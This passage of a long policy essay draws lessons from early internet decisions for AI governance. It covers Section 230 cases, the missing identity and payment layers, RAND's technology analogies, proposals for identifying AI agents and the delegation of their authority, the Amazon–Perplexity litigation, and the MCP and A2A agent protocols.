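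The states' first trial began in Oakland that month and ended in a settlement before the jury reached a verdict. Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to resolve the claims of 47 states, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026). *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* (Clausen and Fernandez, 2026) cites court records for its slightly lower figure. Either amount is about a twelfth of Meta's 2025 revenue. Meta also agreed to daily time limits for children, no notifications during school hours and stronger age checks. Because the case settled, it will not produce an appeal ruling on Section 230. The first trials for school districts are due in February 2027.

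New York's highest court also avoided the main question. In May 2022 a gunman who had absorbed racist conspiracy theories online killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, and victims and their families sued the companies whose services he had used. A lower appeals court dismissed the cases in 2025 under Section 230 and the First Amendment, and the highest court upheld the dismissal by four votes to three on 23 November 2026. The majority did not think the killings were a "natural and foreseeable consequence" of how the companies had designed their platforms (Peltz, 2026, *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*).

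Goldman (2026) explains in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting* that, for Meta, Google and Reddit, this reasoning concerned the cause of the harm and did not depend on Section 230. The court applied Section 230 only to services such as Discord and Twitch, because the plaintiffs had not identified any addictive features in them. Judge Caitlin Halligan, whose vote decided the case, wrote that a young user harmed directly by a platform's design could probably make a sufficient claim. Four of the seven judges were therefore open to the kind of case that KGM won in Los Angeles.

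Congress has not repealed Section 230. Senators Lindsey Graham and Richard Durbin introduced a bill in December 2025 that would repeal it two years after becoming law, but the bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January. A narrower proposal by Durbin and Senator Josh Hawley has a better chance of passing. It would let more victims of child sexual abuse sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated the abuse. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reported in mid-November that the proposal was part of an amendment to the Senate's annual defence bill.

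### Judging Congress and the court separately

Congress had two obvious alternatives in 1995. One was Exon's proposal, which fails the fourth test outright because the Supreme Court struck down its central part within seventeen months. The other was to leave *Stratton Oakmont* to the courts. *Lunney* shows that New York's courts might have corrected the mistake without Congress, but companies would have spent years guessing how much moderation was safe, just as large numbers of people were going online. Congress was right to settle that question early.

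Section 230 would have been better with a sentence about distributors. Adding one would have taken Congress almost no effort, and the law on bookshops and libraries already showed why someone might need to complain about a post that a company had not written. But nobody seems to have proposed such an amendment, and the members who voted 420 to 4 were thinking about pornography and the Prodigy case, so the omission is more regrettable than blameworthy.

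*Zeran* does better on the first two tests, because Zeran's lawyers proposed the alternative and his telephone calls showed the harm. The case against Wilkinson weakens on the third test, because a judge could not write deadlines, counter-notices or penalties for false complaints into the law. He could only choose between full protection and a bare duty to respond to notice, and Godfrey's case in England shows how expensive ignoring one complaint could be under such a duty. Choosing full protection was reasonable given the ambiguous text.

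Congress could have written a notice procedure for defamation, as it did for copyright in 1998. Record companies and film studios had pressed for the copyright procedure, while people defamed online, like Zeran, had no comparable lobby. A full notice rule for defamation would probably have led companies to remove many truthful posts, because they cannot easily tell whether an accusation such as the one against Stratton Oakmont is true. England reduced this problem in 2013 by letting a website keep its protection if it forwards the complaint to the author, who can keep the post up by giving the site a name and address. This protects truthful critics only if they are willing to identify themselves to the site.

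A duty limited to impersonation would have been easier to apply, and its absence looks like the most avoidable failure in this history. AOL could have helped Zeran without judging the truth of anyone's opinions. It could have called the number in the advertisement to find out whose it was, then searched new posts for it.

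## What the five cases share, and how far they carry over to AI

The table applies the four tests to the main alternative in each case, or to two alternatives where a case involved separate decisions.

| Case | Alternative | On the table? | Harm foreseeable? | Affordable? | Lasting and better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Encrypt TCP/IP traffic by 1983 | Yes, from 1977 | Yes | No | Probably not |
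| Identity | An optional standard for proving identity, mid-1990s | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No, few people used it |
| Openness | A fee for commercial use of the web, 1993 | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Openness | Links between messaging networks, 2001 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Uncertain |
| Payment | Payment built into the web, 1995 | In outline | Yes | No | Doubtful |
| Payment | Third-party cookies off by default, 1997 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
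| Liability | A duty to act on complaints of impersonation, 1996–1997 | Only within a broader duty | Yes | Yes | Probably |

People could have foreseen the kind of harm in almost every case, so ignorance explains these decisions less than defenders of the early internet sometimes suggest. The expense and difficulty of the alternatives were a bigger reason. Encryption and payment both needed a large organisation to issue keys or bill customers, and engineers could not create such an organisation by writing a protocol.

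From about 1996 the alternatives took much less work: a browser setting, a condition on a merger, or a paragraph in a law. They usually failed because the people who could act had little reason to. Netscape and Microsoft sold server software to websites, many of which wanted targeted advertising. Record companies lobbied Congress about copyright, but nobody lobbied for people in Zeran's position. The engineers who wrote the cookie standard had a warning and a remedy, and lacked only power over the browser makers. The FCC was an exception. It wanted to restrain AOL and had the authority to do so, but the condition it wrote was too narrow.

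Real ignorance mattered in two areas: scale, as with the short internet address, and the behaviour of large companies. Clark told Woods that he had expected hackers, but that he and his colleagues saw the danger of manipulation by companies with market power only once centralised apps appeared. A few outsiders had guessed at it. Elon University's *The Top 20 Edgy/Incisive Internet Quotes of 1990-1995* includes a 1992 remark by the writer R. U. Sirius, who asked whether corporations would play commercials through people's brain implants 20 per cent of the time, but nobody could have designed a protocol around that remark.

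### What people predicted in the early 1990s

Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database* is a broader record of what people expected, with more than 4,200 statements that about 1,000 people made between 1990 and 1995. Janna Anderson, a professor there, compiled it in 2003 with 65 undergraduates. They started from a list of 200 prominent internet figures, searched books, newspapers and magazines for eight months, and kept every prediction they found. Bill Gates and Nicholas Negroponte of MIT are slightly over-represented because both wrote books about the future.

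Elon University did not mark the predictions right or wrong, because it thought most were too recent to judge. The archive therefore gives no success rate, and many entries are too vague to score. Forecasts with numbers are easier to check. In 1994 Cerf expected 300 million internet users by the end of the decade, while Negroponte guessed a billion by 2000. There were about 400 million in 2000, according to UN statistics reported by TechCentral (2015). The UN's telecommunications agency found that the number of users had doubled in five years to about two billion (ITU, 2010), so it must have reached one billion around 2005.

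Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. One writer in the archive, quoted by Elon University, predicted that encrypted digital money would replace banknotes "with inexorable certainty", a few years before the digital cash company DigiCash went bankrupt. Another argued in 1995 that a network designed to survive a nuclear attack "can withstand corporate America", as quoted in Elon University's *The Top 25 Brief But Biting Internet Quotes of 1990-1995*.

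Book and Frontani (2002), in *Forecasting the Internet*, studied a separate set of 244 predictions from 1993 to 1995, mostly from *Wired* and the national press. They did not grade these predictions either, but judged that the successes far outweighed the gaps. Esther Dyson, for instance, correctly expected middlemen to thrive online when most people expected them to disappear. They also concluded that forecasters had said little about advertising and had mentioned spam only once. But they quote several warnings about spam, as well as a prediction by Dyson that companies would give content away as advertising. Search Engine Watch's *The Once and Future Internet* describes a 1993 conference where speakers were already coming to agree that online advertising would matter.

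In the study of telephone predictions that Book and Frontani later copied, Ithiel de Sola Pool found that the best forecasters considered the technology and the market together. Franks did this with the Gopher fee, weighing both what programmers could build and what journals could pay.

Social effects proved harder to predict, even much later. *Predicting the Internet* (Vogels, Rainie and Anderson, 2020) looks back at surveys from 2005 to 2011 in which experts described life in 2020. In one, 81 per cent agreed that the internet would make people more intelligent by 2020. Jamais Cascio, a futurist who had agreed, said in 2020 that he had "entirely missed" the internet's effect on emotion. The experts split almost evenly on several other questions. In 2011, for example, 51 per cent expected technology companies to protect users from government interference. The respondents were volunteers,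 so these figures don't represent experts in general, but they would have given a legislator little to act on even if they did.

### Forgotten warnings and unexamined successes

People remember the warnings that came true and forget the rest. Book and Frontani quote an engineer who thought widespread spam would destroy the network, and an analyst who expected it to collapse under "flame wars" (exchanges of personal abuse). Both nuisances grew enormously, but the network survived.

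Studying only the warnings that came true can make the people who ignored them look careless. If a hundred warnings circulate and ten come true, the people in charge could have heeded those ten only by acting on all hundred or by having some way to tell which ten to believe. The cookie warning deserved more weight than most because the engineers could describe, step by step, how the harm would happen.

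Decisions that went well attract much less study. Most of the cases in the table are there because somebody regrets the result, and CERN's release of the web is the main exception. Vermeer (2024) suggests that the early internet may be a best case of cooperation between government and industry, in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND. The US government paid for the research, was one of the first customers, and then handed control to private organisations. A history made up only of regrets would omit benefits such as the freedom to open a website without a licence, which came from the same government restraint that left privacy to industry.

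### How one gap widened another

The omissions also did more damage together than they would have separately. Take a small news site in about 2010. Its owners want to recognise returning readers, but the internet has no shared identity system, so they add a Facebook or Google login. They also need income, but they have no easy way to charge a few cents, so they sell advertising space. Advertisers pay more for readers they know something about, and Facebook and Google know a great deal because so many people log in to them. The two companies' advertising income pays for more free services, which attract more accounts.

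Apple's App Store, which opened in 2008, combined identity and payment more directly. Its accounts already had a bank card attached, so a customer could buy a one-dollar app by typing a password. Apple's standard commission was 30 per cent, compared with the 9 per cent DoCoMo had kept in Japan.

Closed messaging then made it hard to leave a platform, because people who left would lose touch with their contacts. Fixing only one gap could also have strengthened the largest companies, as Britain's competition regulator feared when Google planned to block third-party cookies. Clark advises anyone who wants a decentralised system to decide first how money will move through it.

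These gaps do not fully explain why the platforms became so large. Sweden has had a shared identity system since 2003 and a phone payment system run by its banks since 2012, and Swedes still use Facebook and Google. People joined Facebook mainly because their friends were there, and an identity standard would not have changed that.

### RAND's comparison with four technologies

The internet is only one of the precedents people use for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Hatz found the analogy useful for supplying concepts and cautionary examples, and for making radical proposals seem worth discussing. These uses help more with finding options than with choosing between them.

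Vermeer compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering, using four characteristics that affect how governments can control a technology.

| Technology | Dangerous? | Military as well as civilian uses? | Hard for newcomers to develop? | Equipment or materials that governments can control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
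| The internet | No | Yes | Less so over time | Yes |
| Encryption products | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The "no" for the internet's dangers refers mainly to its early years, and the genetic engineering row describes the field in about 1975. Vermeer concludes that AI resembles all four technologies in part and none completely, so the right model depends on how AI develops:

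- If AI is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that governments can monitor, an international agency like the one for nuclear energy might work.
- If the risks are small, governments could leave standards to private bodies, as they did with the internet.
- If AI is dangerous but cheap to build, strict controls could fail as the export limits on encryption did. Vermeer prefers the approach of the biologists who paused some genetic experiments in the 1970s until they had agreed on safety rules.

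Biologists could agree on a pause because they were a small group with similar views of the danger. Many who signed a 2023 call to pause AI development ignored it, and Vermeer expects other pauses to fail without agreement about the risks.

An AI capability can also move from the first situation to the third. Bommasani and colleagues report that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has been falling, even as the most advanced models use more. Controls on equipment may therefore work while a capability is new and stop working a few years later, which would still give governments time to prepare.

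### Will AI markets tip?

Clark thinks AI has one advantage over the internet. In July 2026 he told Woods that AI does not look like a "tippy" market, one that ends with a single winner. People had to join Facebook to reach others on Facebook, but one person can use Claude while a friend uses Gemini.

Arthur's model partly supports him. If earlier adopters add nothing to a product's value, an S user always prefers B, worth 10, to A, worth 6, and the market stays divided. But a person's own past use can also make a product more valuable to them. Suppose an S user starts with A because it came with a new phone, and each month of saved conversations and settings makes A worth 1 more. After five months A is worth 11, and the user stays. Several companies can therefore share a market while most of their customers are locked in. AI agents could also bring back the Facebook problem if they can deal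 only with agents from the same company.

Komaitis, a longtime internet policy specialist, is far more pessimistic. In *How AI Reverses the Political Logic of the Internet* (2026), he argues that open protocols let people leave the platforms built on them, while the most powerful AI systems are closed, centralised and expensive to build. He puts the chance that AI will on balance help democracy at "effectively zero". That is much too confident, since his essay gives no figures and itself describes open-source alternatives. He and Clark are partly discussing different things, because customers may be free to switch between AI companies even if very few companies can afford to compete.

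Competing in AI costs much more than competing on the early web did. Two people at a university laboratory wrote Mosaic. The computing power used to train AI models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024, according to *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025). Even fourfold annual growth multiplies computing power more than 200 million times over fourteen years. Companies have paid for most of the recent work. *Nobody's Blueprint* (Kim, 2026) cites Stanford University's estimate that industry produced nearly 90 per cent of the notable models released in 2024.

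Kim argues that governments have less influence over AI than they had over the early internet, because they designed and paid for the internet's foundations but not AI's. No official can order AI companies to change protocols on a given date, as the Defense Department did with the ARPANET in 1983. But Kim also points out that governments set safety conditions for genetically modified crops without developing the crops. Private ownership may even help in one respect, because a company can subsidise a better product until people adopt it, which nobody could profitably do for TCP/IP. However, a company will do this only if it expects to profit, so safeguards that mainly protect other people may still go unfunded.

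### Speed and uncertainty

AI is spreading much faster than the internet did. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) compares the early internet with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI agents to outside tools and data. About 15 months after MCP's release in November 2024, a researcher counted more than 70,000 potential MCP servers. The internet took roughly two decades to connect a similar number of computers. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because an MCP server is a small program and an early internet host was often an expensive machine shared by many people. Still, there is probably much less time to correct a mistake.

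Governments are moving faster too. Clark said they now respond within a few years, rather than the decades they took with the internet, because they believe they regulated the internet too late and knew too little about it. The European Union's AI Act took effect in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. Quick action does not always last, though. President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI about fifteen months after it was issued.

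The internet's designers knew exactly what their protocols would do with a packet, though not what people would use the network for, but AI developers are often unsure what their own systems will be able to do. Kolt and colleagues explain that a model's average error falls fairly predictably as developers add data and computing power, but that particular abilities can appear suddenly. Their example is a set of mathematics problems that the mathematician Terence Tao expected to remain too hard for AI for several years. Earlier models had solved 2 per cent of them, but OpenAI's o3 solved more than 25 per cent.

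The test of foreseeability is harder to apply to AI. Vermeer notes that people have worried about AI's dangers from the beginning, whereas they mostly did not foresee the internet's risks to safety and national security. With AI, there may therefore be too many warnings and too little evidence about which ones deserve action.

Kolt and colleagues argue that acting early on limited information can still be better than waiting, as when a country closes its borders before a disease has spread. Evidence from other industries also favours early work on standards. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) contrasts telecommunications, where early agreement on definitions and measurements helped, with nanomaterials, where adding them later was expensive. But early action can lock in the wrong choice, as building DES into every packet in 1983 would have done. An early rule is safer if it requires a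 result, such as protection against eavesdropping, and allows the method to be replaced.

### How to tell that a decision is still open

One sign is how many organisations would have to agree to a change. Two browser makers could have blocked most third-party cookies in 1997, and three companies could have linked most American instant messaging in 2001. Longer internet addresses, by contrast, needed new software or equipment all over the world. But a change can fail even when only one company has to agree to it. Google alone controlled Chrome, yet it dropped its plan to block third-party cookies, which many other companies had come to rely on.

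It also helps to ask whose income depends on leaving things as they are. The best time to close a gap is before a company has built a business on it, and that time can be very short. DoubleClick was opposing the cookie rule little more than a year after the company started.

Defaults are unsettled while competing products behave differently and standards are still changing in major ways. Once nearly every product comes with the same setting, few users will change it, as DoubleClick's Merriman correctly said of cookies.

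Switching costs are harder to see from outside. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish practical obstacles to adding security late, such as the need to keep old systems working, from economic ones, such as a safeguard that benefits nobody until others adopt it too. IPv6 faced both, while CardSpace faced mainly economic ones. The simplest evidence of these costs is whether customers change suppliers and whether they can take their data and contacts with them.

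Clark told Woods that it is "still up for grabs" how to identify an AI agent and whether a person it harms can sue.

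## Identifying AI agents and the people behind them

It is undecided whether agents on the open internet must carry an identity that others can check, who would issue it, and what it would reveal about the person responsible. In *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026) want anyone who deals with an agent to be able to find out which agent it is, whom it acts for, who authorised it, what it is authorised to do, and for how long.

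Much of the traffic to websites already comes from software. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) cites a share of about 35 per cent for Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, and more than half for the traffic that Cloudflare, a web-security company, measured in 2025. Much of this software only reads pages, but an agent that can spend money needs closer checking.

### An agent buys two tickets

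Suppose Maya tells her AI assistant to buy two concert tickets before Friday, for no more than $150 in total. The assistant opens a ticket site, finds two seats at $70 each and fills in the order form. The seller allows four tickets per customer, because resellers use software to buy up tickets to popular concerts. The seller has reason to check three things before accepting the order.

| What the seller checks | What can go wrong without it |
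|---|---|
| The agent | A reseller's bot poses as a well-known assistant |
| Its owner | A reseller with 500 agents looks like 500 customers, and the seller has nobody to pursue if payments fail |
| The limits of its authority | The agent misreads the page and buys a $900 package, Maya disputes the charge, and the seller may lose the money |

Online sellers can currently check very little about an AI agent or the person behind it. A browser sends a line of text naming itself, but any program can send the same line. The IP address is not much better, because many agents run on rented machines whose addresses belong to a cloud company. American law has banned using software to get around ticket limits since 2016, but the FTC brought its first cases only in 2021, and the ban is hard to enforce when nobody can find the operator.

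### Signing every request

Web Bot Auth, the proposal with the most visible adoption so far, deals with the first row of the table. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the method. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google. The company that runs Maya's assistant publishes its public keys at a web address. The assistant signs each request with a matching private key and includes the address. The ticket site fetches the keys, checks the signature, and can then record how agents from that address behave.

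Meunier and Major acknowledge that a valid signature does not show who operates the agent, whether it is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator whose agent gets blocked can start again at a new web address. The simplest permitted signature names only the site, so somebody who copies it can attach it to a different order on the same site until it expires, which should preferably happen within 24 hours. For a purchase, the agent should also sign the page's address and a digest of the order.

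OpenAI signs its ChatGPT agent's requests this way, according to CHEQ, which sells bot protection. CHEQ also reports that Google began using the method for its crawlers in June 2026, and that Shopify, whose software runs online shops, lets signed bots make requests faster. According to Akamai's *The new reality of automated traffic*, the company is working on the method with OpenAI and with AgentCore, Amazon's service for building agents. Faster access gives operators a reason to sign now, even if most sites do not yet check signatures, whereas CardSpace never had such an early benefit.

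### Tying agents to domain names

A signature is less useful eight months later, when the agent is gone and someone else may hold its web address. *DNS-Anchored Durable Identity for AI Agents (DNSid)* (Ihsanullah, 2026) proposes a system meant to keep a lasting record. Each agent gets its own domain name and a short signed record in the domain name system, much as DKIM does for email. The record names the domain of the agent's owner, the person or company accountable for it. It also points to both parties' keys, a page showing whether the owner has revoked the agent, and a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. The owner and the agent both sign the first entry in the log. If Maya's tickets turn out to be part of a fraud, an investigator could establish which owner's domain was tied to the agent on the day of the sale.

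The domain doesn't have to show its owner's name, so identifying the owner may require asking the company that registered it or getting a court order. If Maya uses a company's assistant, the company is the accountable party and the seller learns nothing about her. That protects her privacy but does little to stop resellers. If a reseller had 500 accounts at one AI company, the seller would see only that company, which would have to search its own records to find him.

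Domain Name Wire reported that Vint Cerf joined five other advisers to Innovation Labs, the group developing DNSid, in July 2026. He had retired from Google that month at 83. The Next Web's *A father of the internet wants to give AI agents an identity* quotes him asking where agents get their authority and "who is accountable". Cerf expects rival standards to be judged on how well they work, as he thinks TCP/IP was, although the Defense Department also ordered its use.

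Innovation Labs belongs to Identity Digital, which runs domain-name registries and employs Ihsanullah. He writes that DNSid's protections are strongest when each agent has a separately registered domain, which would also earn registries the most money. But the design lets a company put all its agents under a domain it already owns, and Innovation Labs has said it will not itself hold the registration data.

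GoDaddy, which sells domain names, helped write another proposal, the Agent Name Service (ANS). Like DNSid, it combines domain names with a tamper-evident log, but it also helps agents find one another. Techzine's *Infoblox and GoDaddy to identify AI agents via DNS* reports that the network company Infoblox supports ANS. Innovation Labs says several cloud companies are testing DNSid, but it has not named them. Neither scheme appears to have a large public user yet.

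### Identities that nobody issues

An agent can also make its own identifier. In *Self-Certifying Identity and Capability-Based Delegation for Autonomous AI Agents*, Duda, Korczynski and colleagues (2026) create the identifier by putting the agent's public key through two hash functions, which reduce any input to a short string of fixed length. The identifier fits in 32 letters and digits. Finding a different key that gives the same identifier is practically impossible, so an agent can prove the identifier is its own by signing with the matching private key.

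This suits agents that exist for only a few minutes, but a reseller can make 500 identifiers as easily as one. Duda and colleagues therefore separate identity from trust. They expect a seller to trust an agent because of the company behind it, which the seller will usually recognise by its domain name. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes tying each identity to a piece of hardware. This should make identities expensive to create in bulk, but it could also give people's machines a permanent identifier that sites could use to track them.

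DNSid, ANS and these two designs are drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Anyone may submit a draft, and none of these four has become a standard. A slide at an ITU (2026) workshop in Geneva that June listed about a dozen approaches under the IETF alone.

### What Maya allowed the agent to do

The seller still does not know about Maya's limit of $150. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (Tobin South and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by extending the standards behind login buttons such as Google's with three linked digital statements: one identifies Maya, one identifies the agent, and the third, a delegation, records what she lets the agent do and until when. The ticket site checks the signatures and confirms that two tickets for $140 are within the delegation. It can refuse the $900 package, and if Maya later denies having sent an agent,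 the site has a signed record.

However, a seller that can read the delegation also learns that Maya would pay $150, and so has a reason to charge her that much. The web's unused "ChargeTo" line had the same flaw. It would be safer if Maya's bank held the limit and told the seller only whether the purchase was approved. Card networks are well placed to arrange this, and Visa and Mastercard both have schemes for purchases by agents.

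Delegation gets harder when Maya's assistant passes the job to a specialised ticket agent, which may use another company's payment agent. Each agent should receive no more authority than the one before it had, and Maya should be able to cancel all of that authority at once. Komaitis and Chowdhury worry that in a long chain, investigators may be able to trace an action even though nobody accepts responsibility for it.

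In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running copy of an AI system, such as the one handling Maya's order, an ID linked to information like safety certificates and past incidents. A site could then block one malfunctioning copy without blocking the same company's other customers. Both papers describe research designs, but the login standards that South and colleagues build on are already widely used.

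### Proving that a customer is human

Dishonest operators can ignore all of this. A reseller's agent can leave out the signature and imitate a person using an ordinary browser. Such operators have more reason to disguise their agents when sites treat agents more strictly, and sites may respond by asking everyone to prove they are human.

*Personhood credentials* (2024), by Steven Adler and colleagues, describes a way to do this without giving a name. It works roughly like this:

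1. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that Maya is a real person who does not already have one of its credentials. It signs a credential linked to a secret number on her phone.
2. At the ticket site, the phone combines the secret with the site's name to produce a pseudonym. The site cannot work backwards to the secret.
3. The phone adds a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the site that a valid credential lies behind the pseudonym without revealing which one.

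Maya has the same pseudonym every time she visits the ticket site and a different one at her newspaper. The two companies cannot link the two pseudonyms, even with the issuer's help. Cameron proposed much the same thing in 2005 in his fourth law of identity. The ticket site can also enforce its limit of four tickets without knowing anyone's name, because 500 agents using one reseller's credential would all have the same pseudonym.

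The credential does not show that a person is at the keyboard. A reseller could pay 500 people to lend him their credentials, although this would cost more than opening 500 free accounts. Issuers would also gain the power to deny people credentials. World, which OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded, is the best-known attempt at a worldwide system. It scans people's irises to check that nobody registers twice. Spain's data-protection regulator ordered World to stop collecting data there in March 2024.

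### Digital wallets and age checks

The European Union has chosen governments as the main issuers of digital identity. A 2024 regulation requires every member state to offer a free digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet is a phone app that holds official documents and can reveal a single fact from them, for example that the owner is over 18. Using the wallet is voluntary, but banks and some other businesses must accept it by about the end of 2027.

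In 2024 a group of cryptographers objected that the planned design would not prevent tracking. An ordinary digital signature is unique, so two sites that see the same signed credential can tell they have the same visitor. Giving each person a batch of single-use credentials stops the sites from comparing them, but an issuer that keeps copies can still help a site identify someone. Longfellow, a zero-knowledge system from Google, avoids this by letting a phone prove a fact from an ordinary signed credential without showing the signature.

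Lawmakers have not waited for this technology. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court let Texas require pornography sites to check visitors' ages. A year later the House of Representatives passed the KIDS Act, a children's safety bill whose age checks would apply nationally.

The effect of age checks on privacy depends on how sites do them. A wallet could share only the fact that a visitor is over 18, but many sites ask for a photograph of an identity document or estimate age from a picture of the visitor's face. In October 2025 Discord disclosed that attackers who broke into a contractor's customer-service system might have seen about 70,000 users' identity documents. Some of those users had sent them to appeal a decision about their age. South Korea's real-name rule had encouraged the same kind of collection. Age checks are easier to justify than real-name rules because they protect children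 and need only a yes or no. Since a yes or no is enough, it is harder to defend a law that lets sites collect whole documents when a more private method is available.

### Agents without names

Rescorla and Barnes want to give agents similar privacy. If every agent has its own identity, a site's owner can track what each one reads across visits and block any they dislike, including a competitor's. Rescorla and Barnes propose that an operator register with an "anchor", an organisation that checks whether the operator meets certain conditions, such as being a registered company. The agent then uses a zero-knowledge proof to show a site that some accepted anchor has approved its operator.

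The proof includes a number calculated from the site's name and the current period, so the site can detect an agent that tries to register twice. The site then issues a credential that is good for a limited number of requests, which slows down an agent that overloads the site without revealing which agent it is. Meunier, who helped write Web Bot Auth, also helped design the system that Rescorla and Barnes build on, so the two approaches may end up being used side by side.

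Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that anonymity has drawbacks. A site could not ban a particular agent or audit its behaviour, and would find it harder to notice an agent trying stolen passwords. If an anchor's checks are easy to pass, one operator can collect many credentials. A few widely accepted anchors could also become as powerful as the sites they are meant to restrain. The proposal suits an agent that compares prices on public pages better than one that places an order, because a seller who isn't paid needs to know who owes the money.

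### Amazon and Perplexity

Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity shows how much depends on who controls access. Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional assistant that can shop. Amazon tried to block the assistant, sent Perplexity a letter demanding that it stop, and then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the law under which Morris was convicted for his worm. A trial judge temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon's store.

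On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted that order. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains the reasoning. The user's browser fetches a page from Amazon, and the assistant sends a screenshot of it to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the assistant to carry out in the browser. Those servers never contact Amazon's, so Perplexity had not "accessed" Amazon's computers. The assistant had not either, because the law applies to persons and the judges called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The user was therefore the one who accessed Amazon. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make customers who used an agent into criminals.

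EFF, which had filed a brief supporting this interpretation, welcomed the ruling because large companies often use the Act to intimidate people who make useful tools. But the judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under the Act and a similar California law. They left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds for its assistant's actions. In a footnote, they added that Amazon may still regulate its customers through its terms of service, as Eric Goldman points out in comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026).

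Goldman recalls a 2007 case that is closer to Maya's tickets. Ticketmaster successfully sued RMG, which supplied ticket brokers with buying software and, as Goldman understands it, passed their requests through its own addresses to avoid blocks. He asks whether, under the new reasoning, Ticketmaster should have sued only the brokers. He thinks websites need some right to keep out hostile software, but will claim a broader right than they need.

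The ruling may discourage AI companies from identifying their agents. WSGR Data Advisor advises these companies to avoid direct connections between their own servers and the sites their agents visit. If a company follows this advice, its agent works through the customer's browser, where it is harder to tell from the customer. A shop may then know whose account is in use but not that an agent is using it. By contrast, Web Bot Auth identifies the agent's operator but not the customer.

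Amazon asked the court to reconsider its August ruling, but on 10 September the court left it in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then turned to contract law. Later that month it blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant, and told customers that using an unauthorised agent broke the terms they had accepted. Amazon also filed a new complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). That accusation could matter because the August ruling depended on how Comet worked.

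Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' passwords, though Meta says it cannot see them. Amazon also objects that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages. The complaint about identification is reasonable. But Amazon had also asked Meta to remove the store from Muse altogether, so identifying itself might only have made Muse easier to block. If sites want agents to identify themselves, someone will have to limit the reasons for which a large site can block those that do.

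### When the choice will be hard to reverse

This decision is still open by the measures that worked for the internet, because many designs compete, large companies' agents behave differently from one another, and the best-supported standard is unfinished. The IETF working group on Web Bot Auth had planned to submit its main specifications for approval in April 2026, but Meunier and Major were still revising their draft in August. Ihsanullah's draft expires on 31 December unless he renews it.

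Publishing a standard would matter less than changing how sites treat unsigned requests. Authenticated email became normal only when Google and Yahoo began to require it from bulk senders. Cloudflare and Akamai each handle traffic for so many websites that either could make signing normal for agents by blocking unsigned ones by default. Once shops depend on that filter, changing what a signed identity reveals would mean persuading all of them and every agent's operator.

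Another sign will be whether newcomers can still take part. If a two-person start-up can register its agent in minutes and buy Maya's tickets at most shops, the identity system is working much like today's website certificates. If the start-up first needs approval from Amazon, or from one of three or four anchors that everyone accepts, those companies will decide who may build an agent. For people without agents, the equivalent change would be ordinary sites asking every visitor for a wallet or a personhood credential.

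## Open protocols and open weights in AI

A start-up that can register its agent in minutes still has to connect it to shops and databases, find a model to run it on, and win customers from the assistants they already use. Its chances depend on three separate decisions that people discuss under the word "open". Companies can publish the protocols that agents use to reach tools and each other. They can publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run and change the models. They can also let customers take their history and settings to another assistant. A company can do some of these and not others. Anthropic, for example, created the most widely used open protocol for agents but keeps its own models closed.

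### One order, two protocols

IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* gives the example of a shop whose software would use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to check its stock and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) to order more from a supplier when stock is low.

MCP connects an AI model to a tool, in this case the stock database:

1. The shop's program asks the database's MCP server what tools it offers, and the server returns a list with descriptions.
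2. The model picks a tool, say "check stock", and fills in "kettles".
3. The program sends the request, and the server returns the answer, which is four.

Without a common format, programmers would have to connect every assistant to every tool separately. Ten assistants and 1,000 tools would need 10,000 connections. With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), each assistant and each tool needs only one connection, for a total of 1,010.

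The supplier's agent belongs to another company, so the shop cannot use its tools directly. A2A lets the shop hand over the job instead:

1. The supplier publishes an "agent card", a file at a fixed address on its website. It lists what the agent can do, how to reach it and how to log in.
2. The shop's agent reads the card and sends a message asking for 50 kettles.
3. The supplier's agent opens a numbered task and reports its state, such as "working", or "input required" if it needs a delivery address.
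4. When the task is complete, it returns the result, such as an order confirmation.

In *A2A v1.0*, a guide for programmers, Ghumare (2026) explains that a shop dealing with a supplier's agent never sees that agent's model, tools or plans. This suits companies that want to trade without exposing their systems, but the shop also cannot check how the agent arrived at a price.

### Who can change the protocols

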